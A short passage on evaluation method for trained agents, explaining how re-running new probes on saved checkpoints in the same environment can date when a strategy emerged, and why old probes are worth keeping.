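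If the checkpoints were saved, researchers can run the new probes on all of them. Ten new probes on 13 checkpoints, at 385 episodes each, take about 50,000 episodes, compared with 210,000 for the original 42. The checkpoints have to run in the same environment as before, because if the developers have fixed a simulator quirk that a strategy relied on, the old agents will fail the new probe for a reason unrelated to their training. Without saved checkpoints, results for the new probes begin at the revision, and researchers can't tell whether the strategy was already there.

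Running a new probe on earlier checkpoints can show when a strategy emerged, but not whether the existing suite would have detected it. Researchers who write a probe after watching the latest agent have chosen a behavior that this agent shows, so they should expect scores to rise across checkpoints. Better evidence comes from the results of the old probes, in their original form, while the strategy was emerging. This is a reason to keep the old probes, including those on which the agent already scores 100%, since a later drop can reveal the loss of a skill.
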